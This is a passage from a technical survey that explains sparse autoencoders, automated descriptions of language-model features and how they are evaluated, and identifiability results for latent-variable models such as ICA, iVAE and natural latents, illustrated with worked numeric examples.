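Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also exactly 5 times the third. The activations add up to 7 in the first version and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the second, which has only one active feature.

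Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

### In what sense the features are latent variables

The same objective follows from a latent-variable model known as sparse coding. Suppose nobody observes the activations a, and each has an exponential prior with rate β, which makes small values more likely than large ones. The observed vector x then follows a normal distribution around Wa with variance σ². The negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

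‖x − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁.

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's objective with λ = 2σ²β. The activations that minimise it are the most probable ones given x, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

With a single feature, λ = 1 and an input of 3, the quantity to minimise is (3 − a)² + a, and the best activation is 2.5. With an input of 0.4, the best activation is 0. The prior therefore sets weak features to 0 and makes strong ones look slightly weaker than they are.

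The autoencoder only partly resembles a probabilistic latent variable model. Sparse coding searches for the best activations for each vector, whereas the autoencoder's encoder estimates them in one step and may miss the best ones. The encoder also gives no posterior, so a reader can't tell how uncertain an activation is. The exponential prior is an unrealistic description of the data because its samples are never exactly zero, so every feature would always be at least slightly active. Finally, the autoencoder models another network's vectors rather than the text, so its features may help reconstruct those vectors without being units that the network uses.

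Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the objective from a model closer to LDA. They model embeddings, each of which represents a whole document as one vector. Their model draws topics from a document's mixture, as LDA does, but each draw produces a vector instead of a word. This vector has random length and points roughly in the topic's direction. The document's embedding is the sum of these vectors plus noise. Dividing each feature's activation by the total gives the topic shares, so a document that activates three features at 6, 3 and 1 has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

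The derivation assumes that the contributions are numerous and tiny, that each points exactly along its topic's direction, and that the topics' total strengths are independent given the mixture. It is also weak where Girrbach and Akata take a parameter κ to be large, so that a document's actual topic weights match its underlying mixture, but then set κ to 1 to obtain the penalty. The sparse-coding argument yields the same penalty without using topics, so their result is better evidence that people can interpret an autoencoder as a topic model than that they have to.

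A feature in this model also has only a direction, without word probabilities. After training the autoencoder, Girrbach and Akata freeze it, learn the probabilities, and merge its features into 50 to 500 topics. On five text collections, using 50 topics, a language model found the intruding word 54% of the time for their topics, compared with 45% for topics from the best of eight neural topic models. They did not test LDA, although it did at least as well as newer models in the ProxAnn study.

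Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes in the data rather than controls for changing what a model does. If so, the texts that activate a feature may be a poor guide to its effects.

### From activating texts to a sentence

Automated description has three steps:

1. Run many texts through the network and collect those that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
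3. Use the explanation to predict activations on other texts, and compare the predictions with the real ones.

In an early large-scale project published in 2023, Bills and colleagues applied this method to about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron and then used it to simulate the neuron's activations. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

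The three texts that most strongly activate an invented feature are "He struck out on a third strike", "The pitcher needed one more strike" and "A strike on the outside corner". The explainer writes "baseball", and someone else suggests "the word strike". The table gives the feature's highest activation in each of six new texts and each explanation's prediction, where 1 means active.

| New text | Activation | "Baseball" | "The word strike" |
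|---|---|---|---|
| The umpire called a strike. | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| His first pitch was a strike. | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Dock workers voted to strike. | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| The shortstop dropped the ball. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boil the pasta for nine minutes. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The senator declined to comment. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the activations is 0.42 for "baseball" and 0.99 for "the word strike", but only the texts about the dock workers and the shortstop distinguish the two explanations. Without those texts, both explanations score above 0.99. The remaining texts are the first two, which activate the feature strongly, and the last two, which are unrelated.

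Simulation takes a lot of compute because the language model has to predict a number for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. For the feature above, a correct mark would be on "strike", not "umpire". Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores. Researchers often report either test as the chance that the model ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, the measure Galárraga used for rules.

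### Do high-scoring descriptions fit new text?

Bills and colleagues calculated each score from ten texts, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how an incorrect explanation can get a perfect score on such a test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so they can't expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will contain it.

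Huang and colleagues therefore tested for both kinds of error. They took 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of all explanations. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the explanation.

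The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, with an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, the original scores were barely correlated with the F1 scores (−0.1), but this is weak evidence about explanations in general because every neuron in the group had a high original score.

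Some errors are hard to count because the explanations are vague. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". One explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. A short program would specify which punctuation marks count, though it would be harder to write one for a theme such as religious liberty.

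### Changing a neuron to see what happens

A neuron may respond to years even though the network doesn't use its value. To test for this, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between prompts. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They recorded the neuron's value on a second prompt with the year 2000, then inserted that value while the network processed the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year that the network uses, the answer should change to 2001.

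Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Because a single neuron may have little effect, they also swapped groups of neurons whose explanations mention the same concept. Neurons chosen by explanation had more effect than randomly chosen neurons on the numbers task, but about the same effect on the others. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs had much larger effects on every task, so useful neurons existed and the explanations mostly failed to identify them.

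An engineer who used these explanations to choose which neurons to edit would therefore do little better than picking neurons at random. The same may not be true of sparse autoencoder features, which researchers designed partly because single neurons are hard to interpret.

### Descriptions based on the output

If a description has to predict a feature's effects, the explainer can be given evidence of those effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to do this. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W_U that the network uses to score possible next tokens:

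w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the network's final rescaling step. The highest entries of w are the tokens that the feature should promote, and the lowest are those it should suppress. This takes one multiplication but ignores everything that later layers might do with the feature. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose scores change most on average. In both methods, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

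A reader may need to know both which inputs activate a feature and how the feature affects the model's outputs. For example, one feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description would miss the concept of war if it were based only on the inputs, and the business setting if it were based only on the outputs.

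Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and neurons in four language models. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This test is lenient, because the description "baseball" would pass for the invented feature if one of its five sentences contained "strike" and the feature stayed inactive on all the others. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features while the network wrote text. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, and it would choose correctly a third of the time by chance.

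Descriptions from activating texts usually scored higher on the input test, and descriptions from outputs scored higher on the output test, often by large margins. For Gemma-2, combining the evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Still, the best output scores were about 66% for features of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. The best output scores were between 45% and 50% for features and neurons of the MLP layers, which add their results to that vector.

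The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of pairs, the input and output descriptions were similar, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. A further 23% described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. In the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear connection.

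Output descriptions can also help when no texts are known to activate a feature. In some autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for a sample of dead features, using the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts had only one ordinary token after the start-of-text marker. The features they activated had seemed dead partly because of the choice of texts in the dataset.

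### Four scores for one description

A single pass mark can't show what is wrong with a description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores instead:

- **Clarity** compares texts that a language model writes from the description with ordinary texts. It is high if the first group activates the feature more strongly.
- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison between existing texts that do and don't contain the concept.
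- **Purity** is high if texts without the concept rarely produce strong activations.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far changing the feature makes the network write about the concept. Here the word covers only a feature's effects, not its values.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2A − 1|, where A is the chance that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random text without it. They are 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly. The formula for faithfulness is

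max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀),

where R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the largest share at any other setting. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations at zero and in 25% at the best setting, the score is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17.

That is also the average for one set of sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the averages for 1,000 random features or neurons. The public descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. Puri and colleagues wrote the others using GPT-4o mini.

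| What the descriptions cover | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 features, public descriptions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 features, public descriptions | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

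These descriptions therefore indicate fairly well which existing texts activate a feature, but they are a weak guide to what the feature does. They are also often too loose to use for generating new texts that activate it. For example, one feature responds to having something "under one's belt", but its description is just "belt". Most texts that activate it contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. A language model asked for sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, so clarity is low. The larger autoencoder scores lower throughout, and Puri and colleagues attribute this to its finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words.

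The difference in faithfulness between neurons and autoencoder features is less informative than it looks, because Puri and colleagues changed the two in different ways. They multiplied the neurons' existing activations by various factors, but set the autoencoder features to multiples of the highest activation they had observed. A neuron that is nearly inactive on a text stays nearly inactive after multiplication, so the neurons had less chance to affect the output.

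A low faithfulness score doesn't always mean that the description is wrong. The feature may have little effect on any concept, or it may suppress the concept in its description, and the score doesn't measure suppression. When Puri and colleagues replaced their usual descriptions with ones based on the tokens a feature promotes, faithfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.29, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Better evidence about outputs therefore improves faithfulness, but most of the shortfall remains.

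Stronger explainers may write better descriptions. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.58 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, while faithfulness stayed at 0.17. Both models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable, so the scores other than faithfulness could now be higher. But if an explainer is given only activating texts, a more capable model may not be better at predicting a feature's effects.

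Puri and colleagues also checked whether high simulation scores indicate good descriptions, using neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. A neuron can therefore have a high simulation score and still respond strongly to something its description leaves out.

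### Random networks and random features

Good descriptions might still reveal little about what a network has learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores overlapped in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers also gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and fuzzing scores dropped to near chance.

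The control suggests why random networks do so well. A network with random weights still starts with the same vector each time it processes "strike". A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "strike", and "the word strike" will describe it accurately even though the network has learned nothing about strikes.

Heap and colleagues found this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 for a feature active on only one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, for a feature spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't show this rise. Anyone who reports a fuzzing score should therefore also report the score for a random copy of the network and say how many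 features are active on only one token.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the activation thresholds and the directions. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that edits facts through the features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

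In the third version, the cosine similarity between a direction and its starting point had to be at least 0.8, so training could still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. When the directions were fixed, the encoder could still learn which texts should activate each feature. The result is evidence that features can get a good average score without being fully learned, but not that the trained features are random.

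The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. An explainer could describe every feature of such an autoencoder correctly and still leave out most of the directions that generated the data.

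### A latent variable with a known answer

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses ordinary-looking prose instead of artificial vectors, but the correct answer is still known. The teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, writes the text. At each token, Jerpelea pushes the model's internal vectors along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The current direction is the hidden state, and the eight states form a ring. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so it lasts about 20 tokens on average.

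Jerpelea then trained a small language model, the student, on about 102 million tokens of this text without telling it the states. For comparison, he calculated what an ideal reader would believe, given the teacher's word probabilities and the rules of the ring. After each token x, the reader's probability for state j is

b(j) ∝ p(x | j, earlier text) × Σᵢ b_old(i) T(i, j),

where T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Suppose the reader is certain that the state was 1. Before the next token, states 1, 2 and 8 have probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025. If that token is three times as likely in state 2 as in the other two, the probability of state 2 rises to 0.075/1.05, or about 0.07. Most tokens carry much less evidence, so even the ideal reader needs several to notice a change.

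The ideal reader's best guess was right for 76.2% of tokens. Jerpelea fitted a linear formula that predicts the ideal reader's probabilities from the student's internal vectors, and the formula's best guess was right for 57.7%. Guessing at random would give 12.5%. The ideal reader's accuracy is the highest anyone could expect, so the 57.7% should be compared with 76.2% rather than 100%.

Two other students served as controls. One learned from text generated without any pushing, and its vectors matched the ideal reader's probabilities poorly. The other learned from text with the same eight directions but random jumps between them, and the formula identified the correct state for about 52% of tokens. Much of the original student's success therefore came from telling the states apart rather than from learning the ring.

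Jerpelea looked for the ring itself by averaging the student's vectors for each state. He used only tokens from before the first change of state, because after a change, traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, could create a ring by themselves. He then fitted a circle to the eight averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the main student but did not stand out for either control. The circle explained only 38% of the variation between the averages.

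This tests what the student represents, and no language model wrote a description of it. Jerpelea also did not change the student's vectors to see whether its writing changed, so the planted variable may be present without affecting the output. But because he knows the state at every token, descriptions could be scored exactly on the same text. An explainer could look at the student's features, write a description for each state, and use it to mark the tokens where that state should be active. The score would have to depend on those marks rather than on the names, because Jerpelea deliberately chose directions whose meanings are hard to recognise in the text.

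## When does a latent variable have a meaning that others can recover?

Jerpelea could score his student model because he had planted the hidden states. With ordinary data nobody knows the true latent variables, and two teams fitting the same kind of model to the same film ratings may find different variables. If one team finds a "science fiction" factor and the other finds nothing like it, the label may be right about the first team's model, but we learn little from it about films in general. Whether the teams should expect to agree depends on a property called identifiability.

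### What identifiability means

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions over the observed data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" whenever the number is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on μ/σ. It is 0.69 when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, and also when the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 20. No estimation method can distinguish these two cases, however many tosses it uses.

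Few latent-variable models pass such a strict test, so researchers usually ask whether a model is identifiable up to certain changes. Some of these changes matter much more than others to someone who has named a latent variable "stroke thickness".

| Change that the data can't rule out | Example | Effect on the name |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering (permutation) | Latent 1 becomes latent 4 | The name moves to a new number |
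| Scaling and sign | z becomes −2z | The name still fits, but high values now mean thin strokes |
| A separate curve for each latent | z becomes z³ | The order of the digits stays the same, but the spacing changes |
| Rotation | z₁ becomes 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | The name may no longer fit any single latent |

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Latent variables are statistically identifiable if every successful training run finds the same ones, up to a stated transformation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the process that generated the data.

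Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to support a claim about the world. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, training a model to reconstruct the data can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Every run might then agree on a single latent variable that combines two distinct features.

### Unmixing independent signals

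Suppose two microphones each record a different mixture of two voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for estimating the voices from the recordings alone. Its model is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s holds the sources (here, the voices) and A is an unknown table of mixing weights. The sources must be independent, and their distributions must not be normal (Gaussian).

To see why Gaussian sources are a problem, take two independent ones with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

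p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so the rotated sources have exactly the same distribution and are just as independent as the originals. Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a counting argument. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Ten recordings have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but the mixing table has 100 unknown weights.

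Now suppose each source is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is 0, the other is √2 or −√2. An analyst who knows the sources are independent can therefore reject this rotation.

ICA can find the right rotation by looking for the weighted sum whose distribution is least Gaussian. This works because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. One measure is the average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For the mixture y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ of the two ±1 sources, it is

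E[y⁴] = 1 + sin²(2θ).

The average of y⁴ is 2 for an equal mixture and falls to 1, its furthest from 3, when y is a single source. If both sources were Gaussian, it would be 3 at every angle, and the search could not find the sources. The values s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂ all give the same minimum, so the order and signs of the sources remain unknown. Their scale is also arbitrary, and is fixed by the convention that each has variance 1.

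*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes that the mixing table is sparse, which removes the rotation even for Gaussian sources. Suppose the first source affects only two of the measurements and the second affects only two others. A 45-degree rotation would make each source affect all four, so an analyst who expects a sparse table would prefer the original pair.

### The impossibility theorem

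The decoder of a variational autoencoder can bend its latent space as well as rotate and stretch it. Researchers often hope these models will learn a disentangled representation, in which changing one underlying factor, such as the size of an object, changes only one latent variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone.

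Their theorem covers any model with at least two independent continuous latent variables. It states that there are infinitely many reversible functions f that mix all of them together while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the data come from latent variables z through a decoder g, so that x = g(z).
2. Define new latent variables ẑ = f(z), and a new decoder that first undoes f and then applies g. The new model produces the same distribution of data.
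3. A training method sees only the data, so it can't tell which model generated them. If its representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to ẑ.

One simple function of this kind takes two independent latent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1. It converts each to the Gaussian value with the same rank, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts both back. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.84, 0.5) moves to about (0.76, 0.76). Raising only the first original variable from 0.5 to 0.84 thus raises both new ones, which are still independent and uniform. ICA could rule out a plain rotation of uniform sources, but here the conversions to and from Gaussian values hide the rotation, and a flexible decoder can undo the whole function.

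Disentanglement may still work in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which assumptions they rely on.

They also tested how well existing methods work without labels. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six kinds of variational autoencoder, seven sets of simple images, six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds. Because they knew the true factors behind each image, such as shape and position, they could score the models on six measures of disentanglement.

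On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with poor settings could therefore outscore one with good settings if it had a better seed.

A user without labels also has trouble recognising a lucky run. Locatello and colleagues found no clear link between disentanglement scores and quantities that can be calculated without labels, such as the reconstruction error. They then compared settings chosen for their disentanglement score on one dataset with settings chosen at random. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time with a new seed on the same dataset and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

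These results come from methods from 2018 or earlier, tested on small, artificial images. The scores are also imperfect. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the measures don't always agree and differ systematically.

### What side information adds

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) restores identifiability by using a second observed variable, u. This can be almost anything that changes the distribution of the latent variables, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Their model, iVAE, replaces the prior p(z) with p(z | u) and assumes that the latent variables are independent once u is known.

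Suppose a model of handwriting has latent variables for thickness and slant, and u is the writer's school. Thickness and slant both have mean 0 at each of two schools. At school A, thickness has a variance of 1 and slant has a variance of 4, while at school B the variances are swapped. If the schools contribute equal numbers of writers, rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees gives two variables that are uncorrelated in the combined data. However, their correlation is −0.6 within school A and 0.6 within school B. This violates the model's assumption that the latent variables are independent within each school, which rules out the rotation.

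This wouldn't work if the schools differed only in their average thickness and slant. If the latent variables were Gaussian with equal variance, the rotated variables would also be independent within each school. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a linear ambiguity always remains in such cases.

Their main theorem also requires that different latent values never produce the same noise-free data, and that u take enough values with sufficiently varied effects. For five Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances both depend on u, u must take at least 11 values. Under these conditions and some technical ones, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each. A variable that represents thickness could still be called "thickness" after both changes.

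In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 values of u, iVAE scored above 0.95 on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned latent variable with a true one and averages the correlations. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the variables.

A high MCC doesn't always mean that a model has recovered the true variables. Suppose two true variables have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and a model learns only their average and stores it twice. The average has a correlation of 0.95 with each variable, so the MCC is 0.95 even though the model hasn't separated them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports misleading scores of up to 0.97 for correlated variables and finds that every measure of identifiability fails in at least one common setting. This problem should matter less in the iVAE simulation,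 which generated the latent variables independently within each value of u.

The guarantee does not cover discrete data, such as words or yes-or-no answers, which text models and many recommenders use. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that identification is possible for such data.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) had already used side information. It trained a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u was random, and proved that this could recover the latent variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) uses observed attributes as side information and examines when the recovered structure also holds for attributes that weren't in the data.

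### Other routes to identifiability

Some recent work restricts the decoder instead. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) shows that polynomial decoders determine the latent variables up to a linear transformation and a shift. This rules out nonlinear distortion but still allows rotation, so the individual coordinates would have no fixed meaning.

Nelson and colleagues consider decoders that nearly preserve distances. If such a decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and training fully determines the model's outputs, then two runs give the same latent variables up to a rotation, a reflection, a shift and an error of at most

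ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. With L = 0 the error is zero. With L = 0.01 it can be 0.14 times cΔ, and with L = 0.1 it can be 0.46 times cΔ, so even slight stretching loosens the guarantee noticeably. The bent map in the uniform example changes distances by different amounts in different places, so a decoder that undoes it wouldn't meet the condition if the original decoder did.

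ICA can determine the remaining rotation, provided the latent variables aren't Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues therefore train an ordinary autoencoder and apply ICA to its latent variables. On several artificial datasets, this simple method separated the true factors about as well as some of the best specialised models. In a large model of microscope images, it separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches, and the model then worked better on new data.

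Their result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it adds an assumption. To claim that the latent variables match the true ones, they must also assume that the process behind the data nearly preserves distances and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. They concede that even the condition on the decoder is hard to test.

LeJEPA trains an encoder without a decoder, so it never reconstructs the data. *DSReg* (2026) describes a theorem by Klindt and colleagues showing that, under Gaussian assumptions, LeJEPA recovers the latent variables up to a rotation. *DSReg* aims to recover each variable separately.

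A user may not need to recover every latent variable. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) gives the example of a robot picking up an object, where the positions of the object and the gripper matter but the lighting does not. The paper argues that researchers can make weaker assumptions if they try to identify only the variables that matter for the task.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

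Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested statistical identifiability directly. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activity from the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The two received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Because the order of the features is arbitrary, the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They matched the features once by the weights that detect them and once by the directions that rebuild the network's activity. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features qualified, even though the 0.7 threshold is fairly lenient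 and allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its closest available partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Features shared by more autoencoders tended to have higher-scoring descriptions, but a high score doesn't guarantee that another run will find the same feature.

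Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or allowing more of them to be active at once reduced it. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the activations were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of this kind had found more than 90% of features in common. But the more stable design is not necessarily more accurate, since TopK recovered far more of the known directions than the other designs did in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

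One-to-one matching may also exaggerate the differences. If one autoencoder has a feature for all punctuation and another has separate features for commas and full stops, at most one of the separate features can be matched with the punctuation feature. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

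### Natural latents

Two models can also have different latent variables that can be translated into one another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one person can be sure that such a translation exists without knowing the other person's latent variables.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂. Their latent variables, A and B, may be different. The theorem uses two conditions:

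- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known, so it accounts for everything they share.
- **Redundancy:** anyone can work out the latent variable exactly from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent variable A is a natural latent and Bob's latent variable B satisfies mediation, then A is a function of B, so anyone who knows the value of B can work out the value of A.

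A short calculation proves this for discrete variables. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Choose any possible value b of Bob's latent variable, and let q be the probability that A = a when B = b. Then

q = P(f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = a | b)

= P(f₁(X₁) = a | b) × P(f₂(X₂) = a | b)

= q².

The first line holds because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. The second follows from mediation, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given b. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value a has probability 0 or 1 given b. These probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1, and b determines A.

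The proof needs redundancy only for Alice's latent variable and mediation only for Bob's. But a variable that never changes also satisfies redundancy, and translating it would be useless. Requiring Alice's variable to satisfy mediation too ensures that it captures everything the two pieces of data share.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent variable on their own.

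For example, suppose two newspapers report whether the home team won a match, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to print a photograph. The result, a single bit, is a natural latent because either report reveals it and the reports are independent once it is known. Bob's latent variable might be the result together with whether the first paper printed a photograph. Each of its four possible values determines the result, as the theorem requires. But the result doesn't determine Bob's variable, because it doesn't reveal whether the first paper printed a photograph.

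Now suppose the papers print no photographs, the home team wins half its matches, and each paper independently gets the result wrong 10% of the time. Each paper then contains one noisy copy of the result.

| | Second paper reports a win | Second paper reports no win |
|---|---|---|
| First paper reports a win | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First paper reports no win | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The true result still satisfies mediation, because the papers' errors are independent. But it fails redundancy, because it can't be determined with certainty from either paper alone. If Bob uses the first paper's report as his latent variable, he can work out Alice's correctly only 90% of the time.

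Choosing a different latent variable wouldn't help Alice. All four combinations of reports can occur, so f₁ and f₂ always agree only if they give the same answer for every report. Any redundant variable is therefore constant, and a constant doesn't satisfy mediation because the two reports are correlated, so no exact natural latent exists here.

### When the conditions hold approximately

Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to such cases by measuring uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about A that remains once B is known is at most

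ε_med + 2ε_red,

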